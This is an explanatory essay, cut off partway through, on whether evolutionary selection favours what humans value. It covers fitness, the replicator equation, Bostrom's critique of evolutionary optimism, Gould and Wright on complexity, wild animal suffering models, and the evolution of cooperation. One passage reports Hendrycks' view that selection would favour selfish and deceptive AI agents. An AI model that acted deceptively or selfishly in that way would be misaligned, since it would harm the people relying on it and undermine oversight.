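# Does evolutionary selection favour what humans value, and should we accept the future it produces?

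## Selection, fitness and value

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that survive or reproduce better than their rivals become more common. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858 to explain how species change and why organisms suit their surroundings so well. Writers on culture, economics and technology have since applied it to customs, firms and computer programs, and some have used it to forecast where life and civilisation are heading. This raises two questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether selection tends to produce things that humans value, such as consciousness, cooperation and joy. The second is whether we should accept an outcome because selection produced it.

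### What selection requires

The most cited statement of the conditions for evolution by selection is in the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential spread). Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

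Lewontin's original inheritance principle is slightly wrong, because the trait has to pass from parent to offspring but fitness itself need not. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which height runs in families and, for one generation only, tall individuals have more offspring than short ones. The next generation is still taller. Godfrey-Smith also points out that the speed of reproduction matters. If every individual of two types splits into exactly two, but one type takes a day and the other takes two days, the faster type takes over even though every individual has the same number of offspring.

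Meeting the conditions does not guarantee change, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations in which each type does better when it is rare. Such populations settle at a stable mixture, and selection then keeps them there.

None of the three conditions requires genes. Lewontin remarked that the resemblance between parent and offspring could just as well be cultural. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

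The peppered moth is the standard genetic case. Genes determine whether a moth is pale or dark. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, describe how the dark form became common during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the bark on which the moths rest by day, and how it has declined rapidly since 1970 as the bark has become cleaner. Birds eat the moths they can see. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* recounts Bernard Kettlewell's fieldwork, which showed strong selection against pale moths in polluted woods and against dark ones in woods where lichen survived. Critics later doubted that birds were responsible, so Michael Majerus ran a final set of experiments to meet their objections. Cook and colleagues published the results, which again pointed to birds as the cause.

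The trend towards smaller families is a cultural example of selection. Over the past two centuries, couples in one country after another began having fewer children, much too quickly for genes to explain the change. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, the explanation that cultural evolutionists cite most is prestige: people copy those they look up to, so once successful people have few children, others follow. All three conditions for selection are present, since habits of family size vary, people learn them from one another, and some are copied more than others. However, these habits are passed on differently from the moth's traits. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, notes that people learn from teachers, peers and books as well as from parents, so a habit can spread widely even if the people who adopt it leave fewer descendants. Having a small family is therefore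 a fit custom, although the people who adopt it are less fit in the biological sense.

This example is less settled than the moth. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, a paper on why people stop using contraception, presents the copying account alongside one from behavioural ecology, in which parents have fewer children because, once fewer die young, investing more in each one becomes advantageous. Lewontin himself came to reject extending the scheme to culture. In 1999, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports, Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin argued that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or selection, and that forcing it into the scheme leaves out social power and particular histories. One reply is to weaken the requirements, so that practices need only vary, keep some resemblance over time, and in some cases spread because they suit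 local demands better. It seems hard to deny that culture meets these requirements. But the weaker version predicts less, because people choose what they copy, so forecasting which customs will spread requires a theory of what people will want.

### Fitness is relative, and "fitter" does not mean "better"

Fitness is how well a variant spreads or persists in a given environment, compared with its rivals. Lewontin reports an experiment by Sol Spiegelman's group that clearly shows the environment's role. The group let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. With a certain inhibitor in the mixture, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, given enough raw material, a single mutant would have about forty thousand times as many descendants as a single original after an hour. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant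 had no advantage. The mutant's fitness therefore can't be stated without specifying the environment.

Most philosophers of biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility. This is their reply to the old complaint that "survival of the fittest", Herbert Spencer's phrase of 1864, is empty because "the fittest" just means those that survive. On their view, one organism is fitter than another in some environment if it will probably leave more offspring there, though it may be unlucky and leave fewer, just as a fragile glass may never break. This definition needs adjusting, because fitness also depends on how steadily a lineage reproduces and on the length of time over which one counts. If one lineage doubles every year while another stays level in odd years and triples in even ones, both average two offspring a year, but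 over any two years the first multiplies by four and the second by three.

A fitter organism is not necessarily a better one. In Lewontin's account, a tumour is the result of natural selection among the cells of a body, in which some cells escape the normal controls, reproduce faster than their neighbours and crowd them out. The cancer cells are fitter than the healthy ones until they kill the patient. In *Evolution and Ethics*, the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley blamed Spencer's phrase for the confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best", which has a moral flavour. He observed that if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and diatoms (microscopic algae). In an 1890 letter, which appears in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, he wrote that selection "may work towards degradation" and gave the example of epizoa, parasites that live on the outside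 of other animals.

### The replicator equation

Biologists and game theorists usually write the process down as the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and dx_i/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The fitness of type i, f_i, is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share. A type's share rises if the type grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly, so a firm whose sales rise 3% a year loses share in a market that grows 4% a year.

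*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) shows that with only two types the equation simplifies to dx_1/dt = x_1x_2(f_1 − f_2). Suppose a new type makes up 1% of a population and grows faster than the old one by 0.01 per generation. The ratio of new to old then grows by about 1% each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so it has to grow 99-fold for the new type to reach half the population. At a constant rate of 0.01 that takes ln(99)/0.01 = 4.595/0.01, or about 460 generations. Another 460 bring the new type to 99%.

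For humans, at 25 years a generation, the first stretch would take 11,500 years, too slow for anyone to notice in a single lifetime. For bacteria that divide every twenty minutes, it would take under a week. An advantage of this size is realistic. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* puts the disadvantage of dark spittlebugs in a warming climate at 0.0125 to 0.0218, and describes this as towards the low end of what biologists find in nature. The same paper cites an average of 0.113 for selection against dark peppered moths during their decline. Ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance, selection that strong would reduce a type from 99% of the population to half in about forty generations, which is about forty years for the moth.

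When a type's fitness is not constant but depends on how common each type is, selection can lower average fitness. In the game of Hawk and Dove, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, animals contest a benefit. Two Doves share it. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight until one is injured and the other takes the benefit. Suppose the benefit adds 2 to fitness and an injury subtracts 4. In a population of Doves, each animal gains 1 on average, but a lone Hawk among them gains 2, so Hawks spread. They stop spreading when they make up half the population, where both types gain 0.5 on average. Selection favoured the type that was doing better at every step, yet the average gain fell from 1 to 0.5.

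The equation leaves out mutation, chance and, usually, environmental change. Without mutation, a type whose share is zero stays at zero, so the equation describes how existing variants spread or decline but can't be used to predict which new ones will arise. Chance matters most when a type is rare. In a standard model of a finite population with random births and deaths, a type that starts as a single individual with a 1% advantage dies out about 99 times in 100, because its first descendants are too few to survive bad luck. The worked example largely avoids this danger if the population is large, because the type starts at 1% of it. The equation also treats the environment as constant unless someone writes changes into the fitness terms, and an environment is unlikely to stay constant for 460 generations. Dark moths, for example, were on course to take over Britain's industrial districts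 until the country cleaned its air.

Researchers who use the equation to study strategies such as Hawk and Dove normally assume that the types would grow equally fast if they never met. Tarnita and Traulsen also warn that if this assumption is false and population size is limited, the equation can predict the wrong winner, or predict that one type will take over when the two would coexist.

### Three claims and an argument

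People who appeal to evolution when thinking about the future tend to conflate three claims. The first is a prediction that selection will shape the future. The second is a claim of correlation, that selection tends to favour what humans value. The third is a norm that people ought to accept what selection produces.

The prediction, the correlation and the norm can each be true without the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, uses "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution's past record gives good grounds to expect desirable results in future. This view combines the prediction with the correlation. Bostrom accepts that complexity, knowledge and consciousness have increased so far, but doubts that the correlation will last. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes the prediction very seriously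 but denies the correlation, at least for artificial agents, among which he expects selfish and deceptive ones to win. Huxley accepted that selection acts on human society but rejected the norm, because he thought moral progress depends on combating selection. A person could also hold the norm without the correlation, by believing that whatever wins deserves its place, whether or not anyone now alive would like it.

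The case for acceptance, in its fullest form, uses all three:

1. Selection will decide, in large part, what the long-run future contains. (The prediction.)
2. Selection tends to favour what humans value. (The correlation.)
3. If a process tends to favour what humans value, people ought to accept what it produces.
4. So people ought to accept what selection produces. (The norm, from 2 and 3.)
5. So people ought to accept the future that is coming. (From 1 and 4.)

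The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is open to doubt because people might coordinate, or fix their institutions in place, before competition determines the outcome. If they don't, the result is what the researcher Guive Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives change in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Premise 2 depends on evidence, and a good record in one environment may not carry over to the next.

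Premise 3 is probably the weakest of the three, although it looks harmless. If a process usually does some good, that is a reason to interfere with it carefully, but it is a reason to leave the process alone only if interfering would have a worse result. For example, farmers build levees even though river floods tend to enrich the soil.

Some writers skip premises 2 and 3 and assert the norm directly. They then either face Hume's is–ought gap (no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is) or define "good" as what selection favours, which G. E. Moore called the naturalistic fallacy.

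If nothing anyone does could alter the outcome of selection, telling people to accept it is only advice on how to feel. The argument has practical force only where people could resist, steer or slow the process and must decide whether to. So the closer a defender brings premise 1 to the claim that selection's victory is certain, the less guidance the conclusion gives on what to do.

### Three things "value" can mean

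"What humans value" can mean what people care about now, mistakes included, or what they would care about if they knew more and had thought harder. "Value" can also mean what is good regardless of what anyone thinks or would think on reflection. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is good in that last sense, but many arguments about the far future rely on it.

Whether a future counts as good can depend on which sense of "value" is used. Our descendants might be intensely happy but have no families, art or humour, and no interest in any of them. That future is bleak by present human values, but it may be excellent if happiness is good whatever anyone thinks. It is hard to guess what people would think of it on reflection, and they might not agree. Selection may well have favoured hostility to outsiders, which plenty of people endorse now but fewer would after thinking it through.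 Some futures are bad in almost every sense, such as the rich, technically brilliant society Bostrom describes in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

The evidence for premise 2 also depends on the sense of "value". Selection helped to form human desires, so we should expect people to value some of what it favoured in their ancestors, such as food, friends, children and play. This match is little evidence about whether those things are good independently of human desires. Human desires also need not match what increases fitness today. As Bostrom notes, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much as he could to sperm banks, but hardly any man wants to.

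The numbered argument is valid only if "value" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is easiest to support if "value" means what people value now. Premise 3 is most persuasive if it means what is good regardless of what anyone thinks, because people's present wants may be mistaken, and they have a reason to welcome what is really good even when it is strange to them. If a defender uses a different meaning to support each premise, both premises may look sound, but the argument is invalid.

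## Whether life's history shows a trend towards what is good

People most often support premise 2, that selection tends to favour what humans value, by pointing to the history of life. Bostrom sets out this evidence fairly before attacking it. Life began as simple replicators without minds, and it now includes creatures that are conscious, reason and use language. Culture and technology then changed human life much faster than genes could. In the past few hundred years people have come to live longer, produce more per hour of work and know far more about the world. Bostrom is willing to call the overall trend "progress". On the Panglossian view, we can expect biological, cultural and technological evolution to continue this trend.

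Bostrom doubts that we can rely on evolution to produce what is good, because the progress so far may have been luck, and even if it wasn't luck, it may not continue. Whether it was luck is partly a question for biologists, who have argued about it for decades.

### Wright's case for direction

The journalist Robert Wright argued in *Nonzero* (2000) that the direction of history was no accident. The title refers to what game theory calls non-zero-sum games, such as trade, in which both sides can gain, unlike zero-sum games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Wright holds that win-win situations have driven history since life began and have made societies more and more complex. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, describes the end point as cooperation on a planetary scale and considers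 Wright surprisingly successful at finding a direction in history.

The biological half of the case relies more on conflict. In an essay adapted from the book, Wright (1999) describes the bombardier beetle, which stores a harmless mixture in one compartment and a catalyst in another, and combines them into a scalding spray when something attacks. Such a weapon is useful only once other animals have become good at eating beetles. Skunks and one species of mouse have since evolved ways of making the beetle discharge its spray harmlessly. Each side's improvement makes further improvement by the other worthwhile, so both become more complex.

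Wright's best evidence that arms races also enlarge brains comes from the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison, who measured mammal fossils spanning tens of millions of years. In North America, brains grew relative to bodies in both the carnivores and the herbivores they hunted. In comparable South American herbivores, which Wright says faced no predators, relative brain size hardly grew. This is suggestive, but the two continents also differed in other ways.

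Wright also points out that selection has produced some traits repeatedly. Flight has evolved at least three times and eyes dozens of times. He thinks some highly intelligent species was likely to evolve, though he doesn't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable, much as a lottery will have a winner even though each player is very unlikely to win. He thinks love and empathy were likely too, because altruism towards relatives and towards those who return favours has evolved many times. But he concedes that much of what selection creates comes from killing the less fit, and that people who love their families also hate their families' enemies.

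### Gould's random walk

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but denied that anything was pushing them. In *Full House* (1996), as Wright recounts, Gould compared evolution to a drunk on a pavement with a wall on one side and a road on the other. The drunk staggers towards the wall as often as towards the road, but only the wall stops him, so he eventually ends up in the road.

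Gould's *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) describes the least complexity a living thing can have as a wall. For reasons of chemistry and physics, life started right next to this wall, so it could spread only towards greater complexity.

In a simple model, sixteen lineages start at level 0, the minimum complexity. In each round, half the lineages at every level move up one and half move down one, except that at level 0 the second half stay where they are. After four rounds, there are six lineages at level 0, four at level 1, four at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. Level 0 is still the most common, but the maximum has risen to 4 and the average to about 1.2, even though every lineage above level 0 was as likely to lose complexity as to gain it.

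Gould thought that life's history looks much like this. Bacteria are still the most common form of life, and the E. coli in one person's gut outnumber all the humans who have ever lived. For about five-sixths of its history, life was almost entirely single-celled, which is a long delay if complexity is a great advantage. Parasites often do well by becoming simpler. In Gould's view, humans exist because of thousands of chance events, such as the impact 65 million years ago that wiped out the dinosaurs.

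A random walk of this kind still predicts that maximum complexity will tend to rise, so forecasting greater complexity hardly requires a drive towards it. Premise 2 does require a drive, because it is the claim that selection favours what we value. If minds arose because a few lineages wandered far from the wall, their existence is poor evidence that selection favours minds.

Gould also argued that because local environments change more or less at random, with seas advancing and retreating, organisms that adapt to them should change at random too. Wright replied that an animal's environment consists largely of other living things, whose complexity has grown. This seems right but limited. In his 1994 article, Gould accepted that arms races give some trends "local predictability", but he thought they couldn't explain why there were crabs and snails to have an arms race in the first place.

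### What biologists found when they looked for a drive

The two sides make different predictions about lineages that are well away from the wall. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* describes the standard test, which the biologist Daniel McShea developed. Researchers choose ancestors of above-average complexity, so that the wall has little influence, and count how often their descendants are more complex and how often they are less complex. Gains and losses should be about equally frequent in a random walk, while gains should be more frequent if there is a drive.

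The early results supported Gould. McShea compared the backbones of ancestors and descendants about 30 million years apart in squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins, measuring how much the vertebrae in each animal differed from one another in length, thickness and four other dimensions. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* reports that most comparisons showed no significant change either way. Gould also cited work by George Boyajian, which found no tendency for the seams in the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, to become more complex.

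Later studies found driven trends in particular groups. Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills examined crustaceans, whose bodies have repeated segments, with limbs that can specialise for different jobs. In *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (2008), they reported a "probably driven" trend towards complexity across many independent branches. The cyanobacteria study found a driven trend in the genomes of photosynthetic bacteria, which are close to Gould's wall.

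In *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, Katrina Jones and colleagues tested seven explanations of how mammal backbones became complex. According to the Stephanie Pierce Lab's *Evolution of complexity* (2019), the backbone changed in leaps, which appear to coincide with increases in aerobic capacity. Fossils of mammals and their extinct relatives fit neither a steady drive towards complexity nor a simple random walk.

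Some groups have drives towards complexity, but nobody has shown one for life as a whole. In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, Adamowicz warned that the crustacean trend "does not describe the history of all life" because simple bacteria remain so successful.

These studies measured limbs, vertebrae and genomes because biologists can count or measure them. Having more kinds of limb isn't obviously good for anyone, including the animal that has them. A drive would support premise 2 only if it were towards something like consciousness or happiness, and the closest evidence of that is Jerison's work on brains.

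### Why observers always find a history of success

A further problem with using our own past as evidence is that observers exist only where life succeeded in producing them. In a thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that on 99.9% of the planets where life emerged, it died out before producing anyone who could wonder about it. Out of a thousand such planets, only one would produce observers. They would look back on an unbroken rise from simple replicators to intelligent beings, just as they would if life had succeeded on all thousand planets.

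Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is biased because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe it. If anyone exists to look, the probability that they will find a successful past is 1 on both the optimistic and the pessimistic hypothesis. Evidence that is equally probable on two hypotheses can't favour either, so Bostrom concludes that life's long record of success doesn't support the optimistic hypothesis.

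The same bias affects lineages on Earth. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* notes that 99.9% of all species have gone extinct, while the ancestors of everyone alive survived at least five mass extinctions. We can't infer from this that we will be equally lucky in future.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on a disputed view about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers think one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. On their view, if each successful planet has the same number of observers, our existence favours success on all thousand planets over success on only one by a factor of a thousand.

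Even on Bostrom's view, the selection effect doesn't apply to all the evidence. Humans could exist whether or not crustaceans had evolved more specialised limbs, so our existence doesn't guarantee that we would find that trend. The same is true of eyes that evolved in lineages far from our own. Bostrom says that only a much more careful look at the details of evolutionary history could get round the selection effect, and repeated evolution in such distant lineages seems the best place to look. This evidence supports Wright's case more strongly for eyes and flight than for human-level intelligence, which as far as we know has evolved only once, in our own lineage, where we were bound to find it.

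### Why a reliable trend could still end

Bostrom's main objection is that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable rather than lucky, the conditions that made it so may not last. He sets aside sudden extinction and loss of complexity, since he thinks complexity could keep increasing while everything we value disappears. Selection favours a trait only while it gives an advantage in the current environment. The mutant RNA, for example, lost its advantage when the inhibitor was missing.

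The recent growth in human welfare is a trend with fragile causes. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom attributes this to people wanting far fewer children than they could support, and to humans reproducing slowly. He calls the mismatch between people's desires and what now increases fitness an evolutionary disequilibrium. If the mismatch disappeared, or technology made reproduction much faster, population growth could overtake economic growth and push incomes back towards subsistence.

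The prosperity of the last two centuries is part of the Panglossian view's most impressive evidence, but it exists because selection has not yet caught up with us. Bostrom argues for being agnostic about where evolution leads, without predicting that selection will catch up. That agnosticism is enough to remove the "good grounds" that the Panglossian view claims to have.

### Suffering in nature

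The history described so far includes only things that Panglossians count in its favour, but the evolution of minds also made suffering possible. In 1860 Darwin wrote to the American botanist Asa Gray that he could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created the ichneumon wasps. The females lay their eggs in or on other insects, often caterpillars, and the larvae eat their hosts alive. Darwin was arguing against benevolent design, but the wasps are also a problem for anyone who thinks selection tends towards the good, because their way of life is a very successful adaptation.

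It is uncertain whether a caterpillar feels anything. Darwin took animal feelings seriously and published a book about the expression of emotions in 1872. According to *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (Veit, 2025), scientists largely neglected the subject during the heyday of behaviourism, which studied only outward behaviour, but have returned to it in recent decades.

The more general argument for pessimism is based on how many offspring animals produce. According to Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), a starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, a lobster about 8,500 at a time and a bullfrog between 6,000 and 20,000. If a population is stable, each mother leaves on average only one daughter that survives to breed, so in most species nearly all the young die early. Ng, an economist, thinks an animal that eats well and mates probably has a good life on balance,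 but one that starves or is eaten before it matures probably has a bad one, which would make most animals' lives bad.

Many eggs die before they develop a nervous system, and some species may not be sentient at all, so not every lost egg is a life of suffering. An animal can also live fairly well for a long time without breeding, as a commenter on Groff's *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019) pointed out. Still, the argument holds as long as a large share of early deaths are painful.

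Ng uses invented figures to show how selection and welfare can conflict. Suppose each adult has ten young, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth +2 and a life cut short is worth −1, the young's total welfare is 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1. If each adult had five young and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. But the first population triples every generation while the second only doubles, so selection favours having ten young, even though their total welfare is lower.

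### Ng's model of pleasure and pain

Ng also tried to show, without figures for how good or bad particular lives are, that we should expect suffering to exceed enjoyment. He starts from the idea that when an animal's circumstances are too varied for fixed responses, pleasure and pain can steer it towards what helps it survive and away from what doesn't. Producing these feelings uses energy and other resources, and each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last.

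In the model, an animal either succeeds, by surviving to mate, or fails, and there are n failures for every success. A success brings enjoyment E, which depends on the resources C_E that go into it, and a failure brings suffering S, which depends on C_S. An animal's motivation to succeed depends on the difference between the two outcomes, which is E + S. However, as Groff explains, an animal pays only for the feeling it actually has, so costs count in proportion to how often each outcome occurs. Selection therefore maximises

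E(C_E) + S(C_S), with C_E + nC_S held constant.

At the maximum,

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. If n is greater than 1, an extra unit must produce more feeling when it goes into suffering than when it goes into enjoyment. Because returns diminish, and Ng assumes that both feelings cost the same to produce, this means that C_S is smaller than C_E. Each failure therefore hurts less than each success pleases. Ng called this a kind of fairness between species, since animals that are more likely to fail suffer less from each failure, relative to the pleasure of success.

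He then judged from the shape of a graph that this reduction was too small to offset the larger number of failures, and that total suffering, nS, would therefore exceed total enjoyment, E. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

### What the correction changes

Twenty-four years later, Ng and the economist Zach Groff found that the last step was wrong. Their paper, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), keeps the equation but shows that diminishing returns alone do not settle whether total suffering exceeds total enjoyment.

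Suppose the amount of feeling is the cost raised to some power a, for both enjoyment and suffering. Any a between 0 and 1 gives diminishing returns. The equation then implies that E equals S multiplied by n to the power a/(1 − a). With eight failures for every success, and S as the suffering of one failure, the totals are:

| Power a | Enjoyment from one success | Suffering from eight failures | Larger total |
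|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2S | 8S | Suffering |
| 1/2 | 8S | 8S | Neither |
| 3/4 | 512S | 8S | Enjoyment |

Groff and Ng's counterexample uses a = 3/4, for which E = n³S. They also give a condition under which the original conclusion follows. Substituting n = S′/E′ into nS > E gives SS′ > EE′. Each side is half the slope of a squared function, and C_S is smaller than C_E, so the inequality holds if the square of the function is concave. This condition requires even the squared amount of feeling to show diminishing returns, and Groff and Ng know of no evidence that it does.

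Groff and Ng's most plausible guess is that feeling rises with the logarithm of its cost, by analogy with perception: people can see that an 11-centimetre line is longer than a 10-centimetre one, but not that a 101-centimetre line is longer than a 100-centimetre one. Even then, whether enjoyment exceeds suffering can depend on the budget. If feeling equals ln(C + 1), where C is its cost, and there are two failures for every success, an average budget of 1 per animal gives total enjoyment of 1.10 and total suffering of 0.81, while a budget of 3 gives 1.79 and 2.20. Groff and Ng tentatively suggest that a larger budget might mean more intense experience. If that is right, the rise of richer minds, which Panglossians count as progress, may have caused suffering to exceed enjoyment.

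The correction removes a proof that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment, but doesn't show that enjoyment exceeds suffering. Groff says suffering "may very well dominate", and agrees that such a speculative model deserves little weight. Groff and Ng add that the model would be less informative if feelings evolved mainly to regulate mood or focus attention, rather than to reward and punish.

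Lukas Gloor, in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), doubts that frequent suffering must be mild. Suffering may be mild for an adult mayfly, which lives for a day or two and gains little from learning to protect its legs. But a sea turtle that survives its first weeks may live for another fifty years or more, and will need its limbs all that time. Selection acts on pain through the turtles that survive, so Gloor sees no reason why a hatchling should feel less when a bird eats it, however common that is. Hunger also can't fade just because it is frequent, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

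Better measurements would not settle every disagreement either. Another commenter on Groff's account believes that no amount of pleasure in other lives can outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering, which would make the balance in nature negative almost whatever the model predicts. People who accept such trade-offs still have to account for suffering that serves no purpose, such as arthritis in old animals or the effects of internal parasites. Gloor argues that no equally common surplus of happiness offsets it, because an animal in chronic pain can often still breed, whereas one in permanent bliss would probably stop doing what it must to survive.

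## How selection has produced cooperation, affection and play

Besides chronic pain, selection has given animals parental care, friendship and play. Biologists have worked out several ways it can produce these, each of which works only under certain conditions. The conditions matter because Bostrom's main objection to the Panglossian view is that whatever made past evolution go well may not last.

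Helping can spread only if its benefits go disproportionately to other helpers. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises someone else's by a larger amount, b. If everybody helps, each individual's fitness is b − c higher than if nobody does. But if individuals meet at random, those who never help receive as much help as anyone else without losing c. They spread until no helpers are left, and average fitness falls along the way, as it does when Hawks invade a population of Doves.

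### Helping relatives

One way to direct help towards other helpers is to help relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

where r is relatedness, roughly the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Help that costs 1 and brings 3 is therefore worth giving to a sibling (1.5 is more than 1) but not to a cousin (0.375 is less). When someone asked the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane whether he would lay down his life for his brother, he said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins.

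North American red squirrels live alone and chase intruders away, so a mother who raises an orphan doesn't gain a useful companion. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, followed 2,230 litters in Yukon over 19 years and found five adoptions. Relatives adopted all five orphans, although most nursing mothers nearby were unrelated to them. The probability of this happening by chance was about 1%.

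Gorrell and colleagues also estimated r, b and c. Adding an orphan lowers the survival chances of the whole litter. For one mother who adopted an orphan when she already had four young, they estimated that the orphan had about a 21% chance of surviving to the next spring in her nest, and that each of her own young's chances fell by about 3.5 percentage points. Genetic tests put her relatedness to the orphan at 0.368, so rb was about 0.078. Her own young carry half her genes, so c was 4 × 0.035 × 0.5 = 0.070, slightly less than rb. Another mother, with three young, could have adopted an orphan with a relatedness of 1/8 but did not. For her, rb was 0.031 and c was 0.053.

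The finding that squirrels adopt only kin is better supported than the finding that they adopt when, and only when, rb exceeds c, because some of the margins are small. The family tree shows only that the first mother's relatedness was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 she would have lost by adopting. In two of the other adoptions, the estimated gain was just 0.0002.

*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues more generally that field studies of this kind don't really test the rule, because they usually start from a behaviour that already exists and then estimate its costs and benefits. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* describes an experiment in which altruism could evolve among robots, and the rule always correctly predicted when it would. So the rule isn't limited to animals, but it does require that help go to relatives, or at least to others with the same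 inherited tendency to help.

### Meeting again

Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other if they are likely to meet again. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which means helping at the first meeting and then doing whatever the partner did last time. Let w be the probability, after each meeting, that there will be another. The expected number of meetings is then 1/(1 − w), and two tit-for-tat players each gain (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Someone who never helps gains b from a tit-for-tat player at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better policy if

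(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

If help takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, the probability of meeting again, w, has to be above one third for helpers to resist an invasion by cheats. The same formula covers help between strangers if w is instead the probability of knowing a stranger's reputation. It does not show that helping will get started, because a population where nobody helps is stable too. Two tit-for-tat players can also retaliate against each other for a long time after one mistake. Strategies that sometimes forgive do better when mistakes happen, so selection can favour forgiveness.

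Reciprocity is hard to observe in the wild because the return favour may come much later. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) needed twenty years of observations to find it in Kenya's superb starlings, which help to feed and guard other birds' young. The starlings switch between breeding and helping, so a bird that receives help one season can return it in another. Of 528 pairs that had the opportunity to reciprocate, 142 did, after an average gap of 272 days. After allowing for kinship, the rate of helping was 169% higher in these pairs than in the others.

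These bonds are about as close to friendship as any recorded in field data. However, Earl and colleagues could not measure exactly how much help each bird gave and received over the years. Their results show that some birds help each other, but they do not show that a bird loses its partner's help when it stops helping, as tit-for-tat requires.

### Choosing partners

Tit-for-tat players cannot change partners, but most animals can leave a bad one. Biologists began to study cooperation as a market in the early 1990s, and *Biological trade and markets* calls it puzzling, in hindsight, that the theory did not include partner choice from the start. When individuals can choose their partners, generosity can benefit the giver by making it more attractive, even if nobody returns the particular favour. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that being chosen as a mate or companion is enough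 of a benefit to the helper. This requires that other partners are available and that individuals can tell the generous ones from the stingy ones.

Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, asked participants to choose partners for a game in which one player decides how to divide some money. When two partners were equally fair, participants typically chose the richer one, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one. This preference was stronger when wealth could change, which makes sense because a rich partner might not stay rich.

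Partner choice favours fair exchange, which does not always mean more kindness. Low-ranking female paper wasps forage for nests in which other females dominate. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* first showed that such females have alternatives. The experimenters removed 34 nests with all their residents except one low-ranking female each, and at least 17 of these females joined others elsewhere. Low-ranking females foraged less for their own group when the experimenters increased their outside options. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* presents a similar model, in which the deals that partners could get elsewhere determine how they share their gains, so an individual with nothing to offer anyone else can't expect much.

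### Competition between groups

Darwin suggested that tribes with more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat other tribes and so spread. But within a tribe, the brave are more likely to die than the cowards. The economist Samuel Bowles asked whether wars between groups of ancestral hunter-gatherers were deadly enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

In the model of Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, altruists pay a cost c, and all they achieve is to improve their group's chance of winning. In each generation a group fights another with probability k. The losing group disappears, and the winners take over its territory and split into two groups. The greatest cost at which altruism can still spread is

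c* = 2kL × [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

where L measures how steeply the chance of winning rises with the share of altruists, F is the fraction of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them, and n is the number of people in a group. Groups have to differ genetically, since otherwise the winners would have no more altruists than the losers.

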